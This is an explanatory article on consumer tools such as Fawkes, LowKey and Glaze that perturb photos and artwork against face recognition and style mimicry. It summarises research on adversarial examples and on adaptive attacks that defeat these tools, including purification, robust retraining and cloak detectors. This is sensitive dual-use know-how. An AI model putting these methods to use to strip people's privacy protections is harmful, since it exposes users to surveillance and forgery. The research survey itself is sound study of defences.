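# The track record of consumer anti-AI protection tools after adaptive attacks

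## How the tools work and what an adaptive attack is

Consumer anti-AI protection tools are programs and services that people use to try to stop AI systems from exploiting their photos, artwork or voices, or to try to recognise AI-generated material. The best-known ones date from 2020 onwards. In July 2020, researchers at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, which alters photos of faces to mislead face recognition. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) reports that it had been downloaded 500,000 times by April 2021. Later tools included LowKey for faces, Glaze, Mist and Nightshade for artwork, Anti-DreamBooth for portraits, PhotoGuard for photos at risk of AI editing, and AntiFake for voices. Over the same years, AI companies promoted invisible watermarks as a safeguard against deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures or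 recordings of real people.

Most of these tools add a protective perturbation, a small computed change to an image or recording that people barely notice but that misleads an AI model. The user is the person who applies the tool, and the adversary is whoever tries to use the protected material anyway, such as a face-recognition company, a style forger or a voice cloner. The other tools use an invisible watermark, a hidden signal in a file that a matching detector checks for. The company whose model generated the file usually adds the watermark. Both perturbations and watermarks have to survive deliberate attempts to remove them.

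### Adversarial examples and feature space

Protective perturbations are based on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a model give a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) produced them in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by searching for the barely perceptible change that most increased an image classifier's error.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that needs only arithmetic. A digital image is a long list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. The simplest kind of model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. With *x* for the image, *w* for the weights and *η* for the perturbation, the score becomes

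*w* · (*x* + *η*) = *w* · *x* + *w* · *η*.

If no number in the image may change by more than a small amount *ε*, the most damaging perturbation raises each number with a positive weight by *ε* and lowers each number with a negative weight by *ε*. Every change pushes the score the same way, so the total shift is *εmn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is how many numbers the image contains. The shift grows with *n*, even though the visible change stays at *ε*. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. If each weight has a size of 0.01 and each number moves by one brightness step out of 255, the score moves by about 5.9. Random noise of the same strength typically moves it by about 0.015, because the increases and decreases in the score mostly cancel.

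Researchers still disagree about how far this explains deep networks, which are not simple sums. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced a network's behaviour along the line from an ordinary image to its adversarial version and found that the network was unusually non-linear in that direction, which contradicts an assumption behind the 2014 account. The vulnerability is not in doubt, and the protection tools do not depend on the explanation, since they find their perturbations by direct search.

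The tools usually disturb a model's description of an image or recording rather than the label it assigns. A part of the model called the feature extractor produces this description as a list of numbers, or feature vector. The numbers work like coordinates in a feature space, where images that the model treats as similar lie close together. Face recognition relies on this closeness. In *SoK*, a survey of tools against facial recognition, Wenger, Shan and colleagues describe how the system extracts a feature vector from an unknown face, compares it with the stored vectors of known people and reports the nearest one if it is near enough.

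A perturbation can move an image to a chosen place in that space. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes a method by Sabour and colleagues that starts from a source image *x* and a quite different target image *t*, and looks for an altered image *x′* that makes

‖*f*(*x′*) − *f*(*t*)‖ as small as possible, while no pixel value of *x′* differs from *x* by more than *ε*.

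Here *f* is the feature extractor and the double bars measure distance. The result looks like *x* to a person, but its features are close to those of *t*. When Sabour and colleagues converted the features back into pictures, the pictures resembled the target. Glaze uses the same method. According to *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), Glaze's target is a copy of the user's painting that a model has redone in another style, and it limits the change with a measure of perceived similarity instead of a cap on each pixel.

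### Surrogate models and transfer

Computing a perturbation requires a model, and users don't have access to the adversary's. Tool makers therefore use a surrogate model, a known model that stands in for the adversary's. They rely on transfer, the extent to which a perturbation made against one model also misleads another. There is good reason to expect some transfer, since Szegedy and colleagues found that one perturbation could fool a second network trained on different images.

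Perturbations seldom transfer fully from one model to another. In tests on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues made an ordinary network misread 89.4% of images with perturbations computed directly against it. The same network misread 40.9% when the perturbations were computed against a larger network trained to resist such attacks. Stronger perturbations can transfer better, but they are more visible. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) needed roughly four times as much distortion to get perturbations that transferred on a standard set of small colour photographs. Transfer remains a problem with newer image generators. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports that protective perturbations can be highly effective on the surrogate model they were computed against and still transfer poorly to models with a different architecture.

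### Poisoning and evasion

Security researchers classify attacks on AI systems by when they act. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes poisoning from evasion. Data poisoning alters training data so that a model trained on it learns something false. Evasion gives an already trained model a misleading input.

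| Tool | What the user protects | What the perturbation disturbs | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes, LowKey | Photos of a face | The link a recognition system forms between a name and a face | Poisoning |
| Glaze, Mist | Artwork | Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on one artist's pictures | Poisoning |
| Anti-DreamBooth | Portraits | Fine-tuning on pictures of one person | Poisoning |
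| Nightshade | Images published online | What a model learns to associate with a word | Poisoning |
| PhotoGuard | Photos | The output of a finished image-editing model | Evasion |
| AntiFake | Voice recordings | The description of a speaker that a cloning model computes from a sample | Evasion |
| Invisible watermark | AI-generated files | Nothing | Neither |

The categories are less distinct than the table suggests. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues class Fawkes and LowKey as poisoning, yet in their main experiments the feature extractor is already trained and stays fixed. The altered photos enter only the reference database of known faces, so that a later, unaltered photo of the same person has no close match there. Wenger and colleagues treat corrupting the extractor's training and disrupting the reference database as separate strategies.

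Style mimicry is the use of a generative model to make new images in a particular artist's style. Tools against it mix the two types in another way. The image generators they target have an encoder, which compresses a picture into a list of features, and a denoiser, which learns to build such lists out of random noise. Glaze misleads the already trained encoder, so the fine-tuned model learns from the wrong features. Anti-DreamBooth targets the denoiser, and Mist targets both. For all poisoning tools, the perturbation has to work on whatever model the adversary trains after the user has published the file.

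### Purification

An adversary can purify a protected file, which means processing it to weaken the perturbation while keeping the content. This is possible because the outlines, colours and shapes in a picture are strong and redundant, whereas the perturbation is weak and depends on exact values. Compression, blurring and resizing remove fine detail, including part of the perturbation. More thorough methods rebuild the picture by adding enough random noise to overwhelm the perturbation, then having a generative model restore a clean image. Because that model learned from ordinary pictures, it restores mostly the picture. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, the purifier is an image-editing model that redraws the protected image and differs in design from the surrogate.

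Purification can fail against perturbations designed to survive it. Carlini and Wagner examined a mild blur as a way to neutralise adversarial examples. It worked on 80% of the weaker ones when the person who made them had not accounted for it. When Carlini and Wagner included the blur in the computation, they found adversarial examples that survived it and were no more distorted than before. A tool maker who knows which processing to expect can likewise compute a perturbation that withstands it. MetaCloak, a successor to Anti-DreamBooth that Peng and colleagues describe, includes several common transformations in its search for this reason, but the adversary chooses the processing and may use one the tool maker did not expect.

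An adversary can also leave the protected file as it is and change the model. The adversary runs the tool on other pictures, then trains the model on the originals and the protected copies until it treats them alike. *CAT* (2025), short for Contrastive Adversarial Training, proposes training as an alternative to purification, which it says all earlier published adaptive attacks on image protections had used.

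### What makes an attack adaptive

Tool makers test their protections against purification, often using a standard list of techniques. One representative paper, *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), tested its protected images against noise, blur, JPEG compression, resizing and an upscaling model, each at preset strengths. Based on an automated image score, it concluded that the protection was robust against common techniques. That conclusion fairly describes the result, but the tests provide little evidence of how the protection would hold up against an attacker who tries a technique not on the list.

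An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a specific protection, using knowledge of how it works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) sets out the standard that the field still cites. The evaluator first states a threat model, which describes the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and then considers what attack could defeat this particular defence. Carlini and colleagues consider withstanding existing attacks in their default form necessary but not sufficient, because those attacks were tuned to earlier defences. Critics must keep to the threat model too. An attack that exceeds its limits may be useful research, but it does not refute the claim made for the defence.

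*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) shows how small the step from a listed test to an adaptive one can be. Glaze's makers had claimed that it resisted a two-stage purification that compresses an image and then enlarges it with an upscaling model. Hönig and colleagues looked into why this purification performed badly and found that the upscaler, which was built to cope with noise, magnified the traces of compression. They replaced the compression with added noise, kept the upscaler, and removed much of the protection.

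It is fair to assume that the adversary knows the tool. In security, this assumption dates to the nineteenth century and is named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held that a system should stay secure even if everything about it is public except a small, replaceable secret such as a key. The assumption is especially safe for consumer tools, because anyone, including an adversary, can download the program or use the website and run it on as many pictures as they like.

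### The record of defences against adversarial examples

The case for adaptive testing rests on a decade of defences that passed their developers' tests and failed later ones. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. One detector caught 98.5% of adversarial digits when the attacker did not know about it. When Carlini and Wagner designed an attack to fool both the detector and the classifier, it succeeded every time, with only about 10% more distortion. A failed adaptive attack may just have been poorly designed. Another detector, which relied on randomness, still caught 60% of adversarial examples in their first adaptive attempt. They worked out why the attempt had failed, rewrote it and reached 98% success, though with larger perturbations than for any other method they tested.

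Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found a common cause for many of these failures. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest. Seven of the nine defences they studied from ICLR 2018, a leading conference, made the gradient useless, for example with rounding steps or randomness. Standard attacks then failed, although the weaknesses remained. Athalye and colleagues used approximate gradients to circumvent six of the seven completely and the other in part. The remaining two defences, which trained the model on adversarial examples, did not have this flaw, and the attacks did not overturn the claims of the better-known one.

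*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences whose creators tested them with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and circumvented every one. They had expected to fail against one of them because its creators seemed to have done everything right. That defence used a separate detector for each kind of object, and its creators' own attack had used the small change it was allowed to make to try to fool all the detectors at once, when fooling one was enough. The corrected attack cut the defence's accuracy from 30% to 11%. Tramèr and colleagues also give an informal rule, which applies to any fixed list of countermeasures, that for every known attack somebody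 can build a defence that stops it and is still not robust.

Not everyone learned this lesson. Carlini had broken more than 30 published defences by the time he wrote *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024), which describes a paper at a top security conference. That paper reported over 60% accuracy on digits under changes large enough to turn every image solid grey. No method can exceed 10% in that case, because the images are identical and there are ten digits to guess from. Changing one line of the test code brought the accuracy to zero, and the defence's developers revised it twice, but both versions were just as easy to break.

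These counts are not failure rates for defences in general, because Tramèr and colleagues picked their thirteen to illustrate different ideas, and Athalye and colleagues left out two defences that came with mathematical proofs. The record does show that a maker's own test, even a careful one, is weak evidence of security.

Consumer tools reverse the roles in the older research, where the defender owned the model and the attacker perturbed the input. With these tools the user perturbs the input, so Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call the user the attacker. Attackers kept winning in the older research, but users lack some of their advantages. The researchers who broke those defences could usually inspect the model and try again until something worked. A user computes a perturbation against a surrogate model, publishes the file and, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out, cannot find out whether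 it worked. A tool maker who promises protection also takes on the defender's burden of proof. Athalye and colleagues observe that one successful method is enough to break a defence, while the defender must show that none exists.

### What to ask of each tool

Evaluating a tool starts with establishing what its makers claimed and for which version. "Protection" may mean that a recognition system names the wrong person, that human judges find an imitation unconvincing, or that an automated score drops. A result for one release may not hold for the next.

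Wenger and colleagues note that designers of tools against facial recognition generally assume the system's operator works at scale and has no special interest in the user. That assumption does not hold for a stalker or for a company that trains its system on the tool's output.

It also matters who ran the test, because a tool's makers have reason to stop testing once it holds up, while outside researchers have reason to publish when it fails. The useful details are therefore whether the attack was adaptive and whether it targeted protection the tool claimed to provide.

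Finally, attacks differ in what the adversary needs. Some require a copy of the tool, access to a model's inner workings, some unprotected pictures of the same person, or specialist skill. Others require only free software and the patience to wait for a better model. Many users are still protected from the people they actually worry about if an attack requires a research laboratory, but not if it requires only an ordinary image upscaler.

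## Fawkes and LowKey: altering photos to defeat face recognition

Fawkes is a free desktop program that cloaks photos of a face before the user posts them online. In *Fawkes*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) assumed an adversary like Clearview AI, a private company that had collected more than three billion photos from the internet and trained a system that could recognise millions of people, without their consent. Such an adversary has plenty of computing power and a large stock of labelled public photos, but no access to the user's private albums. They assumed the user had a laptop and a publicly available feature extractor.

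The user does not control the street camera that may photograph them later. Fawkes therefore alters the reference photos that the adversary collects beforehand.

### How Fawkes computes a cloak

Fawkes first chooses a stranger for the user to resemble. It randomly selects candidates from a public collection of labelled face photos, runs their photos through the feature extractor Φ and computes each candidate's average position in feature space. It then measures the distance from each average to the closest of the user's own photos. The candidate with the largest distance becomes the target, *T*. In the paper's illustration, the user is the actress Gwyneth Paltrow and the target is the actor Patrick Dempsey.

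Next, the program pairs every photo *x* of the user with a random photo *x_T* of the target and searches for the cloak *δ* that will

minimise Dist(Φ(*x_T*), Φ(*x* ⊕ *δ*)), subject to |*δ*| < *ρ*.

Here *x* ⊕ *δ* is the cloaked photo, Dist is the straight-line distance between two feature vectors, and |*δ*| measures how visible the change is, up to a limit of *ρ*. Shan and colleagues measured visibility with DSSIM, an index of structural difference between two images, and set *ρ* to 0.007.

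Shan and colleagues describe an ideal version of the program that has no target and pushes the features as far as possible from where they started. They chose to use a target because it gives the search a direction in a very complicated space, and because a search without one can end at extreme feature values that an adversary would notice. Each photo also gets its own cloak, so the adversary cannot find one pattern and subtract it from every photo.

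Finally, users themselves have to keep uncloaked photos off the internet, or at least unlinked to their names, for instance by removing tags from friends' pictures.

The target does not have to be in the adversary's database. A system built on cloaked photos associates the user's name with the target's region of feature space. An uncloaked photo of the user still falls in the user's own region, where the system has no entry under that name, so it matches the photo to the nearest other person.

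In an invented example with only two features per photo, the adversary's database holds one cloaked photo of Alice and one ordinary photo of Bob. A camera then takes a new photo of Alice, which the extractor places at (0.9, 0.1).

| Stored photo | Position | Distance from the new photo of Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, cloaked | (0, 1) | √(0.9² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.27 |
| Bob | (0.8, 0.3) | √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22 |
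| Alice, the same cloaked file after the adversary retrains the extractor | (0.95, 0.05) | √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.07 |

With the original extractor, the system picks Bob, who is far closer. Suppose the adversary retrains the extractor so that cloaks no longer mislead it, while Bob and the new photo stay where they were. Alice's stored photo moves to (0.95, 0.05) and becomes the nearest match. Her cloaked file has not changed, and she cannot find out that it has stopped working.

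### What the makers measured in 2020

Shan and colleagues counted a cloak as successful when the system failed to recognise an unaltered photo of the user. If the user and adversary had the same feature extractor, the system missed every such photo once the visibility budget passed 0.005. With different extractors, ordinary cloaks changed the features only slightly. The researchers therefore hardened the surrogate model used to compute the cloaks by first training it on adversarial examples. Small changes affect a hardened model less, and cloaks that fool it transfer better to other models. These cloaks protected at least 95% of photos against each of the four extractors in the study, and 100% when the adversary trained an extractor from scratch. All four extractors came from two training collections and two network designs, so the adversary's model was never very different from the user's.

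The best-known result concerns three commercial services: Microsoft Azure Face, Amazon Rekognition and the Chinese service Face++. One of the researchers supplied 82 photos, of which the team uploaded 50 as cloaked references and kept 32 unaltered for testing. Cloaks made with an ordinary surrogate model defeated Azure on all the test photos, Amazon on 34% and Face++ on none. Cloaks made with a hardened surrogate defeated all three services every time, so the widely repeated figure of 100% is based on 32 photos of one person.

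The paper reports that cloaking works less well when the adversary's database is small, because there are fewer people to confuse the user with. The success rate was 68% with two people in the database and over 99% with more than six. Uncloaked photos of the user weaken protection more. Once they made up over 15% of the user's photos in the adversary's collection, protection fell below 39%.

The abstract reports at least 80% protection even with leaked photos, but that figure depends on the user creating a second online account under another name. The user fills this account with photos of someone else, altered so that their features match those of the user's real photos, and the adversary's system learns to associate those features with the second name. Few casual users would go to that trouble. The main test of this measure also assumed that the user knew which feature extractor the adversary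 had.

Shan and colleagues tested some countermeasures to Fawkes. Blurring, added noise and JPEG compression reduced the recognition system's overall accuracy more than they weakened the cloaks. An extractor hardened much more thoroughly than the user's surrogate cut protection to 64%, but the user could bring it back to 100% by accepting a more visible cloak. They concede that somebody might later find a workaround, which would expose photos already posted, and say they are "under no illusion" that Fawkes is future-proof.

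### LowKey

In January 2021, Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Maryland, released LowKey, a web tool with the same purpose. In their paper, *LowKey* (2021), they objected that Fawkes assumes an adversary who trains a model on each individual's photos. The best systems use a ready-made feature extractor and look up the nearest stored photos. They also pointed out that police often want a list of suspects, so a system that puts the right person among its 50 best matches is still useful to them.

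LowKey has no target person. It looks for an altered photo *x′* whose features lie as far as possible from those of the original *x*, by maximising

(1/2*n*) Σᵢ ( ‖*fᵢ*(*A*(*x*)) − *fᵢ*(*A*(*x′*))‖² + ‖*fᵢ*(*A*(*x*)) − *fᵢ*(*A*(*G*(*x′*)))‖² ) − *α* · LPIPS(*x*, *x′*).

The sum runs over *n* = 4 surrogate models *fᵢ*, since a perturbation that fools four different models is more likely to fool a fifth. *A* finds, crops and aligns the face, as real systems do before they extract features. *G* is a blur, and including the blurred photo steers the search towards smooth changes that survive blurring. LPIPS measures how different two images look, and *α* sets how heavily the search penalises that difference. LowKey sets no fixed limit on how visible the change can be, so its strength varies from photo to photo.

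Cherepanova and colleagues used both tools, with Fawkes at its strongest setting, to alter photos of 100 people in FaceScrub, a standard collection of celebrity photos. The table gives the share of new, unaltered photos of these people that each service recognised.

| Service and test | No protection | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, best match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, among the 50 best | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
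| Azure, best match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

The Fawkes column is hard to reconcile with the 100% that the Fawkes team reported. The far larger size of the Maryland database probably doesn't explain the difference, because the Fawkes team said a larger database should help the user. A likelier explanation is that a test on one face could not show how much results vary between people. The Maryland group had a rival tool to promote, but they ran the Fawkes team's own code.

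LowKey was weaker on the large photos that people usually take. In a test with full-size pictures of ten people, Amazon's face recognition still listed the right person among its 50 best matches for 32.5% of test photos at LowKey's strongest setting, and for 59.5% at a milder one. Cherepanova and colleagues advised users to apply LowKey to smaller images. They also warned that it does not protect users all the time and that "specially engineered robust systems" might circumvent it.

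Both tools visibly altered photos. Fawkes added marks such as moustaches or lines on the nose, while LowKey changed the texture of the skin and added spots. *Oriole* (2021), an early paper on breaking Fawkes, reports wrinkles, shadows and purple spots on high-resolution photos cloaked at the standard strength. Making the changes less visible weakened the protection. When the Maryland group made LowKey's changes slightly smaller, the share of photos for which Amazon's face recognition service listed the right person among its 50 best matches rose from 2.4% to 17.2%.

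In April 2021, DoNotPay, a company known for its legal chatbot, added a similar photo filter against facial recognition to its consumer services. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mention it as another tool that an adversary could use online, but they did not test it.

### Azure stops being fooled

By January 2021 the Fawkes team's result against Azure no longer held. In *An exploration of the suitability of Fawkes for practical applications*, Janssen and Carton (2021), two students of security and network engineering, took 101 photos of one of themselves and cloaked 70 with Fawkes 0.3.1. They trained an Azure model on the cloaked photos and on photos of 40 other people, then tested it on the remaining 31 photos of the student.

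Azure identified all 31 photos correctly at every cloaking level. Cloaking lowered its average confidence from 96.6% to 93.1% at the weakest level, 88.9% at the middle level and 79.3% at the strongest. When half of the reference photos were uncloaked, the middle level lowered confidence by less than one percentage point. Adding another 83 people to the database made no difference.

This test also used one face, and Janssen and Carton could not determine the confidence threshold at which Azure reports a match. An operator using a very strict threshold might have failed to match some of the photos.

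On 28 January, in a website notice quoted by Janssen and Carton, the Fawkes team reported a significant change to Azure's underlying model. The team wrote that its experiments "seem to indicate" that the new model had training aimed at the released version of Fawkes. The team inferred this from outside Microsoft, and it also mentioned general improvements to Azure in the same notice.

When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues later tested the original Fawkes against a range of extractors, it substantially raised the error rate of only one, the surrogate model it had used to compute its cloaks. This suggests that Microsoft could have defeated Fawkes through an ordinary upgrade to a different model, without knowing the tool existed.

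The Fawkes team responded in April 2021 with version 1.0. According to Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023), the update added newer surrogate models built with ArcFace, a training method specific to face recognition, and introduced randomness by varying the choice of model. The update could protect photos that users had not yet posted, but not copies that an adversary had already collected.

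### The user moves first

In a 2021 study, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe the contest as a game and argue that earlier work wrongly treated it as static rather than dynamic. In the static game, the user perturbs a set of photos and the adversary trains a model on them. The user wins if the changes are small and the model misidentifies an unaltered photo of the user. In the dynamic game, the user posts new photos each round and both players may change their methods, but the adversary keeps everything from earlier rounds.

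In the dynamic game, the adversary can simply train on older photos whose cloaks no longer work. Suppose that in round ten the adversary discovers a training method that resists every cloak used up to round three. The adversary can then train on the photos from those three rounds and ignore all later ones, however well protected they are. Old photos are good enough because faces change slowly, and a system trained on photos of someone at 20 can still recognise that person at 30. A cloak therefore fails if anybody develops even one model that resists it during that time.

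### Training against the cloaks

To test this reasoning, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used FaceScrub's photos of 530 celebrities. In each trial, one celebrity played the user. The researchers cloaked 70% of that celebrity's photos for the adversary to collect and kept the other 30% unaltered for testing. They repeated every experiment with 20 different celebrities as the user and averaged the results. They tested the original Fawkes 0.3, Fawkes 1.0 and LowKey, each at its strongest setting.

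All three tools worked against an ordinary extractor. The system misidentified 55–77% of protected users' test photos, compared with 8% for unprotected users. The researchers then acted as the adversary and retrained the extractor on clean and cloaked photos of up to 265 other celebrities. To do this, they needed to be able to use the tools but not to know how they worked.

After this training, the error rate for protected users was no higher than for everyone else. ICLR Blogposts' *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a commentary on the study, gives the rate as 5–8%. The retrained extractor's training data included no photos of the test users, and the extractor resisted the cloaks equally well on a second collection of 150 celebrities.

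Hardening a model against adversarial examples is normally difficult, because an attacker can compute new ones against the hardened model. A cloak on a posted photo does not change, so hardening a face recognition model against it is much easier. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues add that this could happen by accident, because many people have both cloaked and clean photos online, and an extractor trained on both would learn to match them.

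Researchers also trained a model to detect cloaked photos, using photos of 25 people, and tested it on photos of 20 others. It caught 99.8% of the cloaked photos, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were cloaked. A detector trained only on Fawkes worked just as well on LowKey, but one trained on LowKey caught only 43.9% of Fawkes photos. An adversary could use a detector to discard a person's cloaked photos and keep the clean ones. Detection may also put users at risk, since the police could take an interest in people who try to avoid recognition.

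### Waiting for a better model

An adversary who knows nothing about the tools can wait for face recognition to improve. Fawkes 1.0 completely fooled its own surrogate model and transferred to several established extractors, but it failed against MagFace, which was published in March 2021, a month before Fawkes 1.0 came out. LowKey did fool MagFace.

LowKey failed against an extractor that the researchers built by fine-tuning CLIP on photos of faces. CLIP is an OpenAI model that links images with text, released in January 2021, the same month as LowKey. The fine-tuned model correctly identified 92% of unaltered test photos. LowKey raised its error rate from about 8% to 16%, which gave users some protection, but the model still recognised them most of the time.

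A more robust model may be less accurate on ordinary photos, which could discourage a company from switching when only a few people use cloaks. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that the company can avoid this problem by keeping its most accurate model and using the robust one only when the first has low confidence in its match. In their tests, fewer than 2% of clean photos needed the second model, and the combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone.

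Users cannot repair the damage by updating their software. A user who had cloaked every photo with Fawkes 1.0 was safe against that version's surrogate model, which had an error rate of 100%. The error rate was only 6% when the user had cloaked half of the photos with version 0.3 and half with version 1.0, because the old cloaks did not fool the model and left it plenty of usable references.

A single clean photo among the references also greatly reduced protection, again because the system picks the nearest match, and one unaltered photo can provide it. Most adults already have clean photos online, so an adversary could restrict its database to pictures from before July 2020, when Fawkes appeared, and avoid cloaks altogether.

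The study has limitations, which Radiya-Dixit and colleagues partly acknowledge. They used curated celebrity photos and had only one person at a time use a tool, which may have made the adversary's task easier than in practice. Other choices favoured the user. The photos were already cropped and aligned, so the cloaks did not have to survive unknown processing, and the researchers counted only the system's top match, although police could work with a longer list. They knew of no face recognition system based on CLIP, so the result against LowKey showed what a new kind of model could do, not what companies were using in 2021. Robust training is the stronger evidence, because it defeated both tools with an ordinary extractor and needed no new invention.

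### Is an arms race impossible?

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that face cloaking cannot lead to an arms race between cloaks and face recognition models, and that legislation is the only real remedy. Their argument rests partly on the fact that users cannot change a photo after someone else has copied it. It also assumes that for any given cloak, some later model will resist it, which is an empirical claim.

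The evidence for this premise is good but incomplete. To test it, the researchers computed perturbations against four image classifiers from 2015 and tried them on later ones. A classifier from December 2015 had 8% accuracy on the perturbed images, compared with 76% on clean ones. One from October 2020 had 57%, compared with 83%. Progress was uneven, with several models from 2019 less robust than one from 2018. Even the best newer model lost a good deal of accuracy. But an adversary can pick the most robust model, so not every new model needs to be robust.

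Secret randomness could in theory stop an adversary from training against the tool. Each user's copy of the program would generate a private key that shaped its cloaks, so an adversary who trained on cloaks from their own copy would learn little about anyone else's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call this an open problem and say that existing tools do not achieve it. The random choice of models in Fawkes 1.0 was evidently not enough, since robust training defeated that version too. An adversary can run a public program many times and see the full range of its output. Even a scheme that worked would not protect users from an adversary who waits for a new model, which can resist cloaks without having trained on them.

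Users could also cooperate by making one user's cloaks imitate another's features, so that the system makes a high-confidence error and never uses its more robust model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reply that the adversary could check each match with a cloak detector, and that users would again have to cloak their photos before knowing which detector they face.

The argument does not apply to disguises that people wear in front of a camera, because the operator of the face recognition system has to choose its system before the wearer chooses a disguise. Florian Tramèr, one of the study's researchers, told the Chicago Maroon that someone who knows an airport uses face recognition can come back every year with a better mask.

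Fawkes's developers have come to agree in part with their critics. In 2020, co-developer Ben Zhao told UChicago CS that he expected some countermeasures in the short term but a lasting role for such tools. In their 2023 survey, Wenger, Zhao and colleagues conclude that no existing tool against face recognition offers long-term robustness, and that perturbations come with no provable guarantee. They suggest that online platforms could protect all users' photos together, including those that friends post. That would help with new photos, but an adversary could still use older ones.

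It is unclear whether temporary protection is worth having. ICLR Blogposts notes that the paper's reviewers were reluctant to accept such a final verdict, and argues for technical tools as a stopgap because laws are slow to arrive and differ between countries. A cloak that works today hinders an adversary who searches today, but it cannot guarantee privacy against one who stores the photo, such as Clearview, whose business is storing photos.

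### Newer tests and tools

Research has continued on both cloaking photos and removing the cloaks. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) reports that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can effectively erase adversarial noise from photos, and it proposes a method meant to weaken this effect. Adversaries can obtain diffusion models ready-made, so they may not need to train against a particular cloaking tool.

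*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, November 2026) casts doubt on how researchers measure protection. It examined how the makers of thirteen face-privacy methods had evaluated them. Most had fed the recognition model a whole photo or a rough crop, whereas deployed systems align the face first. When the researchers put the same protected files through a realistic system, the success rate of one standard type of perturbation fell from 54.8% to about 24%, although nobody had tried to defeat it.

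Neither Fawkes nor LowKey was among the thirteen. Parlayıcı and colleagues point out that LowKey accounted for alignment in 2021 and that later methods stopped doing so. Restoring this step raised protection by 24 to 58 percentage points on a commercial system and three modern recognition models. Perturbations can therefore still mislead current systems that have not been adapted to them. The study did not examine an adversary who trains against the tool, the kind of adversary LowKey failed to stop.

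Other groups are trying to make cloaks people will want to use. *AuraMask* (Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) built cloaks into visible filters that resemble Instagram's. Against open-source recognition models, the filters did about as well as LowKey and better than Fawkes, and 630 participants found them more acceptable than the earlier tools. Lagogiannis and colleagues say such methods are meant to evade, obstruct or buy time, and not necessarily to protect people permanently. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) introduced another open-source tool, FaceCloak, the same month.

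Fawkes was still available for Windows, Mac and Linux in early 2026, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026), but its makers had last updated it in May 2022. BGR suggests that users test it by showing a chatbot the original and cloaked photos and asking whether they show the same person. This test is weak evidence of how well Fawkes works against a face-search company, which uses a different model and may have trained it on Fawkes cloaks. The program now computes cloaks against models that are more than four years old.

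## Glaze: altering artwork to prevent style imitation

In September 2022, professional artists asked the University of Chicago group behind Fawkes for help. People had begun using image generators to imitate individual artists, who felt they had to choose between advertising their work online and keeping it from forgers. The group found that Fawkes and LowKey did not prevent style mimicry, even when they visibly altered the artwork, so it built Glaze, a free program for Windows and Mac released in March 2023. Artists had downloaded it more than 740,000 times by June, according to Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) in *Glaze*.

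### How a forger copies a style

The easiest way to imitate an artist's style is to put the artist's name in the prompt. This works for the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski because the models' training data contained many of his pictures, labelled with his name. It fails for artists whose pictures are rare in that data, so forgers fine-tune a model on those artists' pictures instead. Shan and colleagues say this takes as few as 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. In the first well-known case, a Reddit user fine-tuned a model on the work of the American artist Hollie Mengert and published the model for anyone to use.

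A captioning program first describes each picture, and the forger adds the artist's name, giving captions such as "mountain range by Vincent van Gogh". The generator's encoder then extracts the picture's features, and the training program mixes in random noise *ε*. The denoiser receives the noisy features *z_t*, the noise level *t* and the caption *c*, and has to predict the noise. Fine-tuning adjusts the denoiser to make the error

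‖*ε* − *ε_θ*(*z_t*, *t*, *c*)‖²

as small as possible, where *ε_θ* is the denoiser's prediction. To predict well, the denoiser has to learn what the artist's pictures have in common, and it comes to link those qualities with the artist's name. The forger can then ask for any subject in that style. As Liang and Wu (2023) point out in *Mist*, fine-tuning usually leaves the encoder unchanged, so a perturbation that misleads it keeps working throughout the training.

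### How Glaze shifts a style

The features in a face recognition system mainly describe identity, so Fawkes can use all of its allowed visible distortion to change who a photo appears to show. An image generator has to rebuild a picture from its features, so those features describe objects, positions and colours as well as style. A perturbation that changes all of these at once has little effect on style. Shan and colleagues wanted to change style alone, but it has no mathematical definition, so they used style transfer, in which a model redraws a picture in another style while keeping its subject and composition.

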